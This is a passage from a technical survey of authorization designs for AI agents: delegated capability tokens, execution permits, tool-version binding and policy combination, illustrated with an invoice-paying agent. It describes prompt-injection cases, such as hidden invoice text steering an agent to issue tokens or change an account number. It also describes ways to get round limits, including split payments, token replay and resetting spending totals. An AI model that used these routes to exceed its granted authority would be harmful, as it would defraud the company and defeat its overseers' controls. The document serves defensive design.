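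Neil Madden pointed out on the IETF OAuth group's mailing list that the draft's design gives up a useful property of macaroons. Adding a restriction to a macaroon removes the earlier code, but the parent token in a signed chain remains valid, so a sub-agent that receives the chain has a copy of the broader token. Niki Niyikiza replied that the copy is useless without the parent holder's private key, but conceded that a thief who obtains that key has the parent token's full authority until the token expires or the issuer revokes it.

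An agent's private key therefore needs much the same protection as the bank key. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), a proposal from Accenture Labs, places the agent's key in a wallet, a separate process that returns signed results but never the key. Like other signing services, the wallet doesn't protect against an attacker who steers the agent.

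### A delegation in three steps

Suppose the invoice agent becomes an orchestrating agent that distributes invoices among sub-agents.

1. The finance manager, acting for the owner of the account, signs the token shown above. The orchestrating agent may pay up to 500 euros per invoice.
2. At 10:00 the orchestrating agent derives a token for a sub-agent. It permits payments to S-114 only, up to 100 euros, until 10:10.
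3. At 10:04 the sub-agent presents both tokens and asks the broker to pay S-114 150 euros.

| Check by the broker | Values compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The finance department signed the root token | Signature and trusted public key | Pass |
| The holder of the root token signed the derived token | Orchestrating agent's key | Pass |
| The derived token belongs to this parent | Hash of the root token | Pass |
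| The chain is not too long | Depth 1, maximum 2 | Pass |
| The derived token expires no later than its parent | 10:10 today, 31 December | Pass |
| The derived token is no broader than its parent | S-114 is on the list; 100 is below 500 | Pass |
| The tokens are still valid | 10:04 | Pass |
| The sender holds the last token's key | Sub-agent's signature on the request | Pass |
| The request is within the last token's limits | 150 exceeds 100 | **Fail** |

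The broker refuses the payment even though the chain is valid and the finance manager's own limit would have allowed it. If the sub-agent changed the limit in its token from 100 to 150, the orchestrating agent's signature would no longer be valid. If it derived a further token for itself with a limit of 150, its signature on that token would be valid, but the check against the parent token would fail because the new limit is higher. If it presented the finance manager's token alone, it would fail the proof of possession.

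However, it could ask for 100 euros and then for another 50. Both requests pass, because the limit applies to each call and the token is valid for any invoice number. To prevent this, the orchestrating agent can restrict the token to one invoice, and the broker has to record which invoices it has already paid.

With a macaroon, the broker would test the 150-euro payment against both limits, and the payment would meet the first but fail the second. The broker would not have to compare the limits with each other. Niyikiza's format requires that comparison because the broker applies only the last token's restrictions to the request. The benefit is that anyone who has verified the chain can read the sub-agent's current permission from that token alone.

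If the parent token restricts the supplier, the amount and the invoice, the comparison rules require the derived token to restrict exactly those three parameters. A list of suppliers can shrink to a shorter list or a single name, but it cannot become "any supplier except S-120", because that would admit suppliers who were never on the list.

Narrowing the token also limits prompt injection if the orchestrating agent chose the supplier and the amount before it read any untrusted text. If it takes both from the invoice, text hidden there can lead it to issue a correctly signed token for a payment that is wrong but within the finance manager's limits.

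### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash designed the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) so that agents can use the same tokens when they call tools through the Model Context Protocol and when they pass work to each other through Agent-to-Agent, a protocol from Google. For a single step, AIP has a compact 356-byte token in a widely used format, the signed JSON Web Token (JWT). A Rust program verified one in 0.049 milliseconds on average, and a Python program took 0.189 milliseconds.

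For longer delegations, AIP uses Biscuit, an existing token format that has public-key signatures and expresses restrictions in Datalog, a logic language. The root's block sets the permission, a budget, a maximum delegation depth and an expiry time. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block with a narrower permission and a written reason. The agent that finishes the work can add a last block with a hash of the result and the cost. By default, this block is only that agent's own account of the work, though others can countersign it.

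Prakash says each added block makes the token 340 to 380 bytes larger, but the first one measured slightly more, at 388 bytes in Python and 420 in Rust. A token with five added blocks is about 2.2 to 2.4 kilobytes and takes less than 0.75 milliseconds to verify. In ten runs with two language model calls each, AIP took an average of 2.35 of 2,749 milliseconds, or 0.086 percent. All the tests ran on one machine, but even a much slower verifier would add little to the time a model needs.

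The security test is weaker evidence. AIP rejected all 600 attack attempts, but these were six attacks repeated 100 times each, and Prakash, the sole author, designed them. A signature check gives the same answer every time, so the repetitions add almost nothing. Ordinary signed JWTs stopped four of the six: a call to a tool outside the permission, an expired token, a token checked against the wrong key and an altered token. The two they missed, a delegation beyond the maximum depth and one without a written reason, break rules that AIP itself introduces. Any non-empty text counts as a reason, so an agent could write "work" each time.

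Prakash also lists several attacks that AIP does not prevent. Anyone who captures a valid token can replay it until it expires, unless the connection or a nonce prevents replay. An agent can misuse the tools it is allowed to call. A budget is a ceiling stated in the token. When an agent makes a call, the verifier checks only that this figure is not negative, and doesn't add up what the agent has spent. A budget of 100 euros therefore would not stop the invoice agent from exceeding it through repeated payments unless the broker kept its own total.

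Cryptography provides only part of the guarantee that permissions narrow, though Prakash calls the guarantee cryptographic. Signatures stop a holder from editing or removing a restriction. The verifier still has to evaluate the rules to reject a block that claims more than its parent allows, and Prakash assumes that it does so correctly. The first version of Niyikiza's draft, from March 2026, also described narrowing as "cryptographically enforced", but the June version describes it as something a verifier can check from the signed chain.

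### Narrowing by the agent or by the gateway

In the designs described so far, an agent that holds a token creates the narrower one itself. *Bounded Agents* uses a gateway outside the model instead. At the start of a session, the infrastructure creates a signed envelope with the session's permissions. At each delegation, the gateway computes the recipient's share and signs the envelope again, which took a median of 0.015 milliseconds. The agent issues no permissions itself, so it cannot issue one that is too broad.

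Muruaga defines a permission as a set of resources *R*, a set of action types *A*, a set of data classes *D* and a set of forbidden combinations *X*. Combining two permissions keeps only what both allow and everything that either forbids:

```
S1 ⊓ S2 = (R1 ∩ R2, A1 ∩ A2, D1 ∩ D2, X1 ∪ X2)
```

The gateway applies this rule to the delegating agent's permission and to the permission for the recipient's role. If the orchestrating agent may read and pay, and the sub-agent's role allows it to pay and send mail, the sub-agent may only pay. Any sequence of actions forbidden to the orchestrating agent is also forbidden to the sub-agent.

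The envelope also sets upper limits on six quantities, including delegation depth, the number of irreversible effects and computing cost. A recipient inherits the amount already used, so delegation does not reset the count. Muruaga proves from these rules that the resources an agent can still affect never increase from one delegation to the next, though they can stay the same if a gateway passes on its whole permission. In 99 test scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, an implementation correctly allowed 23 and refused 76. These tests check the program against its design. Nobody has yet checked the proofs by machine.

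Muruaga's model does not check individual parameters. Its gateway can restrict the sub-agent to payments but cannot cap a payment at 100 euros, so it would not stop the request for 150 euros. A company would need an additional check for the amount. The two approaches therefore complement each other.

| | Macaroon | AIP, chained token | Attenuating Agent Tokens | *Bounded Agents* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
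| Who narrows the permission | Any holder | The delegating agent | The delegating agent | The gateway |
| What the verifier needs | The issuer's secret | Public keys | The root issuer's public key | The session's record |
| A stolen copy | Works | Works until expiry, unless the connection or a nonce stops it | Fails without the holder's key | The gateway holds the envelope |
| Limit on one payment | If the verifier can evaluate it | If the verifier has a rule for it | Yes | No |
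| Count across payments | No | No | No | Yes, for its six budgets |

The invoice agent's payments all go through one broker, so a gateway that narrows permissions is easy to add. Tokens that agents narrow themselves are more useful when the work passes to another company, whose agents don't use the first company's gateway.

### OAuth and the Model Context Protocol

Today, most agents that use an authorization standard use OAuth, in which an authorization server issues access tokens. An agent can ask that server to exchange its token for one with fewer rights. The server must be reachable each time an agent delegates this way, and the new token's record of earlier agents is not used to decide access. OAuth does not define a way for an agent to derive a narrower token without the server.

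The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) is part of the 28 July 2026 revision, which was current in September according to WorkOS (2026), a vendor of login software. It builds on OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft. Authorization remains optional, and the rules cover tool servers that agents reach over HTTP. Servers that run as local programs should instead take credentials from their environment, one of the places where Hartman warned that an agent might find them.

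When a server uses authorization, the agent's client sends a bearer token with every request. The client must name the server the token is for, and the server must reject tokens meant for other services and must not pass on the tokens it receives. These rules prevent a tool server from using a token for its own service to gain access elsewhere, but they don't limit what a steered agent does at the server the token is meant for.

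Permissions in the Model Context Protocol are usually short labels called scopes, such as `files:write`. A payment server could define a scope for payments, but the label alone would not contain the 500-euro limit. Niyikiza's format builds on an OAuth extension for detailed permissions, but the protocol does not list that extension among the standards it is based on.

Permissions can also grow during a task. If a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server names the missing scope, and the client should request a new token with both the old scopes and the new one. The user then doesn't have to authorize earlier steps again, but by the end of a long task the agent can hold every permission that any step required. To limit each step to the permissions it needs, a broker has to narrow the token again or check every call against its own rules.

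In the same revision, the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions. A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool parameter. A payment server should not track total spending by handle alone, because an agent could reset the total by getting a new handle.

A client may send a server only tokens issued by that server's authorization server, so agents that derive their own tokens cannot send them in place of these access tokens. AIP puts its token in a separate header. Prakash regards OAuth and AIP as complementary, with OAuth authenticating the connection and AIP recording the delegation.

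### Revocation, length and unknown restrictions

When an agent derives a token offline, the issuer has no record of it, and a verifier that works offline cannot detect that someone has withdrawn the permission. Subramanian and Sengupta conclude that revocation is then extremely hard or even impossible, and favour an online check despite the delay. In their example, a user gives a travel agent a budget of 5,000 dollars, and the travel agent passes 1,500 of it to another agent that reserves flights. If the user revokes the first token, a booking service will also refuse the flight agent if it checks the whole chain, but will miss the revocation if it checks only the flight agent's token.

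AIP limits the damage mainly by having tokens expire in less than an hour. Its identity documents can point to a list of revoked keys, but neither implementation checks the list. The sub-agent's ten-minute token limits the damage in the same way, but the sub-agent could still make many payments in that time. In the invoice example, the broker can do better with little extra work. Every payment passes through the broker, so it can keep its own list of revoked tokens and check each link of the chain against that list. It must also handle a revocation that arrives between the check and the payment.

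Each delegation makes the chain larger and adds another private key for an attacker to steal and another agent to manipulate. Five added AIP blocks fit comfortably into the 8 kilobytes that Prakash gives as the limit for an HTTP header, and for tokens above 4 kilobytes AIP can send a reference instead. Niyikiza recommends an upper limit of 256 kibibytes for a whole chain, which is too large for such a header, and doesn't specify how to send it.

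The issuer can set a maximum delegation depth, which holders can lower but not raise. If the limit is too low, an agent that cannot derive a narrower token may hand over a broader one together with its key. A depth limit also cannot stop an agent from making calls on another agent's behalf. The second agent needs no token if it can persuade the first to make a payment.

A restriction works only if the verifier can interpret it. Suppose the orchestrating agent adds "only if the warehouse has confirmed delivery". A broker that ignored this unfamiliar condition could make the payment before delivery was confirmed. Niyikiza's format therefore requires the broker to refuse a request if it does not recognise a type of restriction in the token. The company has to update every verifier before agents can use a new type.

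The verifier must also determine whether one restriction is narrower than another, which is easy for amounts and lists. For file paths, the verifier must first resolve parts such as `..`, or `/invoices/../payroll` would appear to lie inside the invoice folder. The draft's March version included regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, but had no general method for comparing them and accepted a derived pattern only if it was identical to its parent. The June version removed them from the core set. AIP uses Datalog, which allows richer conditions, but a malicious token could contain rules that take the verifier a long time to evaluate. Prakash caps evaluation at 1,000 iterations and recommends a simple profile with four fixed checks as the default.

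Even a familiar restriction can fail if the issuer puts it in the wrong place. Niyikiza's rule that verifiers must refuse unknown restrictions applies only inside the list of permissions, and they must ignore unknown fields elsewhere in the token. If the finance manager's software added a top-level field called `monthly_total` with the value 5,000, the signature would cover it, but the broker would ignore it.

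## Checking one action before it runs

A capability token can be valid for months and cover any number of payments, while a permit covers a single payment. Between the signing of a permit and the payment, someone may still alter the request, withdraw the approval or change the supplier's account number. The Sovereign Execution Broker by He and Yu checks for each of these changes just before it acts. A separate service approves the agent's proposal and signs the permit, which He and Yu call a certificate. The broker then checks only whether the permit still applies, without judging the proposal again.

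### The eight conditions

He and Yu use the example of opening a firewall port. For the paper merchant's invoice, a permit with the same fields would look like this:

```
identifier          P-9071
approved action     pay supplier S-114, 480.00 euros, invoice 2207
evidence            S-114 is on the approved list, account ending 4410
valid               7 October 2026, 10:00 to 10:05
policy version      12
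revocation counter  31
nonce               7f3a90c2
issuer, signature   the approval service
```

The broker acts only if eight conditions hold together. The sign ∧ means "and", so a single false condition leads to refusal.

```
V = Φsig ∧ Φmatch ∧ Φtime ∧ Φpolicy ∧ Φrev ∧ Φdrift ∧ Φreplay ∧ Scopeable
```

| Condition | True if |
|---|---|
| Φsig | The approval service's signature on the permit is valid |
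| Φmatch | The request has the permit's identifier and nonce, and its operation, target and parameters fit the approved action |
| Φtime | The request falls within the validity period |
| Φpolicy | The permit's policy version is the current one |
| Φrev | The permit's revocation counter equals the current counter |
| Φdrift | The target's state differs from the evidence by no more than a set tolerance |
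| Φreplay | The broker has no earlier record of this identifier and nonce |
| Scopeable | The target, or a proxy that every request must pass, can enforce every limit in the approved action |

The last condition can fail even when nobody has done anything wrong. If the bank's temporary credentials cannot limit a payment to 480 euros and no proxy checks the amount, the broker refuses the request without obtaining a credential.

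If all eight conditions hold, the broker obtains a short-lived credential restricted to this action, makes the change and signs a record of the outcome. If any condition fails, it signs a record that includes the failed condition. If the target has changed slightly or the policy has a new version, it can ask the agent to seek approval again.

None of the conditions depends on who sends the request. The request includes the sender's identity, but the permit has no field to compare it with. Another program that obtained the permit could therefore submit it, but it could only trigger the payment the service had approved.

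### An altered account number

Suppose a hidden instruction leads the agent to add a new account number to its request after approval. The signature on the permit is still valid, but Φmatch fails because the approved action has no such parameter.

An attacker might instead change the merchant's account number on the approved list. The request then matches the permit exactly, and only Φdrift can stop the payment. The permit's evidence includes an account ending in 4410, and the broker now finds a different number on the list. Φdrift catches this only if the company has included the account number in the state that the broker compares. It also misses the change if the attacker made it before the approval, because the evidence would then contain the attacker's number.

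### The same permit twice, and a crash

Before the broker obtains a credential, it reserves the nonce by writing the permit's identifier and nonce to a database table that accepts each pair only once. If the agent sends the permit again, the second write fails and the broker refuses. Only one write succeeds even when two copies of the request reach two copies of the broker at the same moment. If each broker instead looked for the pair first and then wrote it, both could find nothing and pay.

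A crash after the reservation is harder to handle because the restarted broker finds the nonce in the table but may have no record of whether the bank received the order. In He and Yu's design, the broker therefore sends the target service an idempotency token, a hash of the identifier and nonce. A service that supports such tokens carries out only one request per token, and the broker can use the token to check whether the change took place. If the crash came before the broker contacted the service, or if the service cannot confirm the outcome, the broker treats the permit as used and the agent needs a new one.

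This rule prevents one permit from causing two payments, but an invoice can still be paid twice if a new permit is signed for it. The new permit has a different identifier and nonce, and so a different idempotency token. If the first order reached the bank, the bank will treat the second as a separate payment. Before signing again, someone has to check whether invoice 2207 has already been paid.

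*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) closes this gap by giving the permit an idempotency key that is separate from its nonce. A second permit with a new nonce but the same key returns the earlier result without repeating the effect. If the company derives the key from the invoice number, a new permit for invoice 2207 cannot cause a second payment. However, the prototype keeps these keys in memory, so it does not preserve them through a crash.

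### Withdrawn approvals and changed circumstances

The revocation counter is one number for the whole system. When an administrator raises it, every permit signed under the old number becomes invalid. The broker so doesn't need a list of withdrawn permits, but if the company cancels one pending payment this way, it must seek fresh approval for all the others. A new policy version also invalidates all earlier permits, even if the change concerns only travel expenses.

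He and Yu's broker fetches the counter every five seconds. In their tests, a new value stopped all pending requests after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most. If the broker loses contact with the revocation service, it uses the stored value, which expires after five seconds, and then refuses all requests. An attacker who cuts the connection can therefore delay revocation by a few seconds.

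The broker reads the counter before it creates the temporary credential, so a revocation that arrives after that read does not stop the action. Zheng and Yang add another check just before the action takes effect. This shortens the interval in which a revocation can arrive too late, but cannot eliminate it as long as the check and the action are separate steps.

For changes in the target, He and Yu define the condition as follows:

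```
Distance(Project(evidence), Project(current state)) ≤ ε
```

`Project` selects the facts that matter for the action, `Distance` measures how much they differ, and ε is the tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, the broker rejected every request whose target had changed, even if only a description or label was different. In a simulated workload, these rejections came to 4.2 percent. A payment needs zero tolerance for the account number but not for the account's balance, so the company has to choose the facts and tolerances for each kind of action. The comparison can also miss a recent change, because cloud providers sometimes return an older state briefly after an update.

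### What the broker's tests measured

He and Yu ran their prototype 5,000 times per configuration, one request at a time, on live AWS services. The table gives the median delay the broker added, in milliseconds. The Kubernetes request changed a deployed application, and the AWS request changed a firewall rule.

| Step | Kubernetes | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Signature, parsing and matching | 0.25 | 0.28 |
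| Reserving the nonce | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Querying the target's current state | 12.10 | 85.30 |
| Creating the temporary credential | 12.10 | 46.70 |
| Writing the record | 0.55 | 1.42 |
| Total | 28.20 | 136.90 |

The signature check and the comparison with the approved action account for less than 1 percent of the delay. Nearly all the rest is spent waiting for other services. On AWS, the check for changes in the target takes the longest, and without it the delay falls to 51.6 milliseconds.

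The AWS figures are not fully consistent. The tables give 46.7 milliseconds for creating a credential, but the text gives 105.2. The paper's conclusion puts the AWS total at about 195 milliseconds, which fits the higher figure. Either delay hardly matters for a payment or a firewall change. Request volume is a tighter limit. The prototype reached 820 requests per second on Kubernetes but only 240 on AWS, where Amazon began to reject requests for credentials.

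The security tests ran 1,000 cases in each of nine scenarios, including uncertified changes, requests that did not match their permit, repeated nonces, outdated policy versions and counters, and a lost connection to the revocation service. The broker stopped every case, but He and Yu wrote the cases themselves, and each one broke a rule that the broker explicitly tests. The result therefore shows only that the program implements those rules. In the lost-connection scenario, the test counts refusals only after the stored counter has expired.

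He and Yu also simulated 50 crashes. In the 25 that came before the broker contacted the target, no change took place. In the other 25, the broker used the idempotency token to determine the result, recorded it correctly, and made no duplicate changes.

### One action, one sequence of bytes

A signature covers bytes, and the same payment can have many byte forms. These two JSON texts contain the same values:

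```json
{"supplier":"S-114","amount":480,"invoice":"2207"}
{ "amount": 480.00, "invoice": "2207", "supplier": "S-114" }
```

If the approval service signs the first text and a program on the way to the broker rewrites it as the second, the signature fails even though nothing of substance has changed. The broker can safely ignore such differences only if it has a reliable rule for which ones are harmless. A *canonical form* provides that rule by assigning exactly one sequence of bytes to each set of values. Every program computes hashes and signatures from that sequence.

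He and Yu use RFC 8785, an internet standard for canonical JSON. Their broker first checks the permit against a strict schema. It then sorts the field names, removes optional spaces and writes special characters in one fixed way before verifying the signature over the result.

A canonical form also protects against two programs reading the same text differently. Some JSON parsers accept a text with two `amount` fields but differ in which one they use. If the first is 480 and the second 4,800, the approval service might read 480 and the broker 4,800. When each program builds the canonical bytes from the values it read, the bytes differ, and the service's signature for 480 fails at the broker.

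Numbers and text need their own encoding rules. In their tests, Zheng and Yang avoid rounding differences by allowing only integers and expressing amounts in whole cents. Their encoder does not implement all of RFC 8785, and they say real use would require explicit rules for Unicode. In Unicode, "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by an accent. The two look the same but have different bytes, so a supplier number is a safer identifier than a supplier's name.

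### When the tool changes but the call does not

Even identical bytes can have different effects in different versions of a tool. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) demonstrates this with GitHub's Model Context Protocol server, which lets agents manage code repositories. A call that creates a repository without stating its visibility creates a private one in version 1.4.0 but a public one in version 1.3.0.

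Suppose a model reads the tool description from version 1.4.0 and correctly leaves out the `private` field. While the call waits for approval, an administrator returns the server to version 1.3.0, and the framework later sends the approved call there. The call's bytes match the approval, but the repository is public. A payment tool could cause the same problem if an omitted currency meant euros in one version and the supplier's own currency in another. He and Yu's permit has no field for the tool's version, so Φmatch would not detect the difference.

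Kim and Kang reproduced the failure with a complete agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a test tool whose default recipient changed while a call was waiting for permission. All 12 delayed calls went to the new recipient. With GitHub's server, calls that stated `private: true` stayed private under both versions. A company can therefore reduce the risk by requiring requests to state every important field, but some changes don't involve omitted fields. For example, one version of DBHub, a database tool, altered data in its read-only mode, and a later version refused the same call.

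One response, proposed in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026), is to put a hash of the agent's complete tool list into the agent's certificate. Each entry in the list contains a tool's identifier, version, permissions and a further hash, which for open-source tools is a hash of the source code. When the agent asks for access, the verifier hashes the current list and refuses if the result differs from the hash in the certificate. The invoice agent would lose access as soon as its payment tool changed, and a person or organisation would have to authorise the new list. Hashing a list of ten tools takes about 5 microseconds.

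The protection is weaker for closed-source tools, because Zhou can hash only their public description, which gives the name, version and interface. If the provider changes the program but not the description, the hash stays the same. Kim and Kang found tools that had changed in this way. For example, two releases of a reference server for Git, a program that tracks versions of files, had the same relevant description, but the older release let a certain argument create a file and the newer one rejected that argument.

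Strict binding also stops work that would have been safe, because a bug fix changes the hash just as an attack does. Kim and Kang propose a finer rule, formation-consistent dispatch, for calls that are already waiting when a tool changes.

1. When the model produces a call, the framework stores the tool description that the model saw, together with a signed record of the program version and configuration behind it.
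2. A gateway sends the call to that version for as long as it accepts calls.
3. After the version's retirement, the gateway may use one successor. The stored record must already include this successor, and an analysis of its source code must show that this particular call keeps to its permitted effects.
4. A last check, directly before the effect, confirms the identity of the program and its configuration.

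Kim and Kang retired version 1.4.0 of GitHub's server in favour of 1.3.0, then compared this rule with simpler ones. They used three calls that stated `private: true` and three that left the field out.

| Rule | Explicitly private calls completed | Calls without the field completed | Public repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version only | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Refuse the whole new release | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
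| Accept the whole new release | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Check each call | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The analysis behind the last row depends on profiles that people write for each tool. A profile describes how one operation turns its arguments into effects, and an error in it can let an unsafe call through. Kim and Kang wrote four profiles and applied them to 32 official releases. The profiles handled 29 without changes, and the other three, whose code had a new structure, went to human review. A company with hundreds of tools would have to write and maintain many more profiles.

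Someone also has to list every setting that can change what a tool does, such as configuration files, feature switches and the versions of services the tool relies on. Changes to any setting missing from the list go unnoticed. On a single machine, the binding and the last check together add less than half a millisecond. With several gateways on separate machines, median latency rose by 10.42 milliseconds for calls sent one after another.

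### Carrying the results of earlier checks to the permit

A permit protects an action only after the permit is signed, and in larger systems several programs handle the request before then. Zheng and Yang give the example of a payment to `alias:merchant:9`, which a policy gateway approves. An adapter then replaces the alias with a bank account number. If the adapter is faulty or under an attacker's control, it can insert the attacker's account. If a service signs the permit after this step, the permit will match the altered payment. The adapter's signature does not help, since it proves only which program produced the request.

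The CONTINUITY design requires each program to pass on signed evidence of what it received and what it changed. For the paper merchant's invoice, the steps would be as follows.

1. **Grant.** The finance manager signs a grant for the task, with the permitted tools and a maximum of 500 euros. A trusted entry program signs the first version of the request.
2. **Origin of each field.** A signed list connects each field with its source and a hash of its value. The amount comes from the invoice, which is untrusted, so it needs a *release*. This is a signed statement that exactly this value from this document may fill this field. A release for 480 euros cannot serve for 490, although both are below the limit.
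3. **Receipts.** Each program that handles the request signs a receipt with hashes of the request before and after its work and a list of changed fields. A verifier compares the two versions itself, so a program cannot conceal a change.
4. **Witness for a change.** When the adapter replaces S-114 with an account number, it must attach a statement, signed by a trusted directory, that the two belong together. The adapter cannot produce the directory's signature.
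5. **Permit.** The verifier checks the whole bundle of evidence and then signs a permit. It contains a hash of the final payment and a hash of the bundle. It also contains the identity of the agent that may use it and of the program that may carry it out.
6. **Last check.** Directly before the payment, that program compares the permit with the actual sender and payment. It also checks again that the policy is current, that nobody has revoked the grant and that the nonce is new.

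Each key is valid for only one role. Someone who steals the adapter's key can sign false receipts but cannot issue a grant, a release or a directory statement. The directory must be correct, because the verifier cannot check whether the account really belongs to the merchant. The verifier also cannot check whether the program that reads the invoice got the amount right. If the program misreads 48.00 as 480.00 and a release confirms that amount, every later step keeps the error.

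Zheng and Yang tested a prototype with 32 kinds of fault in four settings: email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents. They ran 20 variants of each fault in each setting, for a total of 2,560 attacks, and none caused a harmful effect. All 700 legitimate tasks finished, and the prototype referred all 200 tasks with an unconfirmed outside value for further approval. A simpler arrangement, with a policy gateway and a permit for the final action but no evidence connecting them, let 65.6 percent of the attacks through.

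The 65.6 percent depends on which faults were included, and the simpler arrangements were built for the paper. The tests used no language model. The runs with one check switched off at a time are more informative. Attacks succeeded again in 24 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting when the records of where each field came from were removed, and also in 24 when the rules on which fields a program may change were removed. Switching off one check against growing authority had no effect, because other checks caught the same faults.

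The median time for the whole sequence was 7.17 milliseconds, measured without network delays or permanent storage. The evidence for three programs is about 12.4 kibibytes, too large for an HTTP header.

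## Deciding what to approve

The broker does not re-evaluate approved actions, so how well a permit protects the company depends on how sound the decision to sign it was. The company can leave that decision to fixed rules, language models or people.

### Combining rules so that each one can only restrict

The rules for the invoice agent may come from several places. Head office forbids some things everywhere, the finance department sets payment limits, and the payment tool has limits of its own. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, describe a policy language, MAPL, for combining such rules. A policy consists of a set *R* of allowed operations, a set *D* of denied ones, and constraints *C*, such as a maximum amount. Two policies combine as follows:

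```
P1 ∩ P2 = (R1 ∩ R2,  D1 ∪ D2,  tightest(C1, C2))
```

Both policies must allow an operation, a denial in either one is enough to block it, and the lower of two limits applies. For a call to the payment tool, the combination might look like this:

| | Head office | Finance department | Payment tool | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Every tool | Read invoices, pay, send mail | Pay | Pay |
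| Denied | Payments abroad | Payments to S-120 | Nothing | Payments abroad and payments to S-120 |
| Maximum per payment | 1,000 euros | 500 euros | 5,000 euros | 500 euros |

If somebody adds a fourth policy that allows payments of up to 900 euros, the limit stays at 500, because the combined policy uses the lowest limit. It also allows only the operations that every policy allows, and it denies everything that any policy denies. Any action that passes the combined policy would therefore have passed each policy alone. Muruaga's rule for delegation has the same form, but MAPL can also restrict parameters such as the amount.

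This makes exceptions awkward. If the company wants the agent to pay one repair bill of 800 euros, adding a policy won't allow it. MAPL has no overrides, so administrators create a temporary group with its own policy and an end time. In one published example, the group lasts two hours and requires the chief information security officer's approval. During that time, the temporary policy has to replace the finance department's, because combining the two would keep the 500-euro limit.

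In MAPL, losing a policy is more dangerous than adding one, because a missing policy imposes no constraints. If the finance department's policy disappeared from the store, the limit in the table would rise to 1,000 euros and payments to S-120 would go through. Rajagopalan and Rao assume that the store works correctly and that attackers cannot alter it. A more cautious broker would refuse to act when a policy it expects is missing.

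### Signed evidence that an earlier step is complete

Some rules depend on what has already happened, and the agent's own account of that is unreliable. In MAPL, the service that completes a step signs a statement that it did so, and the policy for a later step lists the signed statements it requires. Rajagopalan and Rao call this statement an attestation, a word more often used for hardware evidence of which program is running. In their example, the agent may write a financial report only if a signed `analysis_done` exists, and may email it only if a signed `report_done` exists. A hidden instruction can make the agent try to skip the analysis, but the agent cannot produce the missing signature. MAPL fixes only the dependencies between steps, whereas the signed workflows of Weng and colleagues fix the whole sequence in advance, so MAPL suits tasks whose other steps vary.

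The company could require a `delivery_confirmed` statement from the warehouse's system before each payment. That would prevent payment of the 480-euro invoice for paper that never arrived. The published examples identify the required statement only by name, so the company would also have to tie it to invoice 2207. Otherwise, a delivery confirmed earlier in the same session might clear the wrong invoice. The statement would also still be valid if a clerk confirmed the delivery by ticking the wrong box.

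### The tests of Authenticated Workflows

Rajagopalan and Rao wrote and ran 174 tests. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, which makes the software. The system blocked every attack without blocking any legitimate operation. The tests start from 18 explicit variants of 11 attack patterns and repeat them with other agent frameworks and settings. The repetitions mainly check that the adapters for those frameworks work.

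The paper also checks the system against a list of ten main risks for language model applications from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. It claims protection against nine, all except misinformation, meaning false output that people or programs then rely on. Protection against poisoned data is partial, because the system cannot influence what a model was trained on. The 11 tested patterns fall under only five of the ten risks, so for several of the nine the paper supports its claim only by describing a suitable mechanism. The tests also cannot support the paper's broader claims of deterministic security, which depend on its proofs and their assumptions.

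Checking a local tool call against the rules takes less than a millisecond. An optional check by a language model adds 150 to 500 milliseconds. This second check can block a call that the rules allow, but cannot permit one that they forbid.

### Quotas and approvals in a verified core

A bug in the program that counts can make a quota useless. *Agenra* therefore keeps its records in a core written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about programs written in it. Before a task starts, the application installs two lists of permissions, one for the user and one for the application. Every effect needs a permission from both lists, and each list has its own counters. A payment by the invoice agent would go as follows.

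1. The agent looks up supplier S-114 in the approved list. The core stores the account number from a field that the policy names in advance.
2. The agent proposes a payment. It refers to stored values by handles, so it cannot claim to use one value and submit another.
3. The core retrieves the values. It compares the account with the stored number and checks both quotas and any approval that the policy requires.
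4. If everything fits, the core reduces the quotas and marks the approval as used. Only then does a Python program call the bank.

If the bank call fails, the agent does not get the quota or the approval back, because the payment may still have gone through. If a second lookup returns a different account number, the core invalidates the stored number for the rest of the task. This would catch a change to the approved list between the two lookups.

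Like He and Yu's permit, an approval covers one exact action, but it also fixes the identity of each stored value. If the agent produces the same text again after approval, the core rejects it because the new copy has a new identity. An approval cannot override other rules. If the policy allows only public data to leave the company, a reviewer's consent to send a confidential report has no effect.

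The Lean proofs establish, among other things, that no counter exceeds its quota and that an approval leads to at most one call. They assume that calls arrive one at a time. Much of the surrounding system remains trusted without proof:

- Python code translates the policy, passes data to the core and must then run exactly the call that the core checked.
- The application declares what each tool does. In one test, a batch tool with an incomplete declaration deleted something that the policy had not authorised.
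- The application also decides who may issue approvals, and the core cannot check whether a reviewer judged correctly.
- The separation between the agent and the approval functions relies on Python objects within one process, so a malicious plugin there could bypass it.

In the trials with language models, blocking unauthorised sends did not help the agent complete its task, which was to send the public part of a confidential report to one recipient. Fixed attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model, caused 15 unauthorised sends in 20 runs without a guard, and none with either *Agenra* or a guard written by hand for this task. But with or without a guard, the agent completed the task in only 5 of 20 runs under attack, compared with 5 out of 5 when there was no attack.

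### Letting several models vote

Rules cannot easily judge whether an action makes sense in its context. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, add model-based validators to the approval service that signs permits for their broker. The service first turns the agent's proposal into a structured contract that states the target, the change and how to undo it. It attaches evidence, such as measurements and an incident ticket, and computes a score for the possible damage:

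```
R(C) = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU
```

*B* is the number of systems affected, *P* the additional privileges required, *D* the sensitivity of the data, *I* the difficulty of undoing the action, and *U* the uncertainty in the evidence. Engineers set the weights by replaying past incidents. The score and the policy then determine who has to agree. Fixed rules are enough to approve restarting a simple service, but validators have to approve a rollback, and both validators and people have to approve a firewall change. Agents may never delete audit logs.

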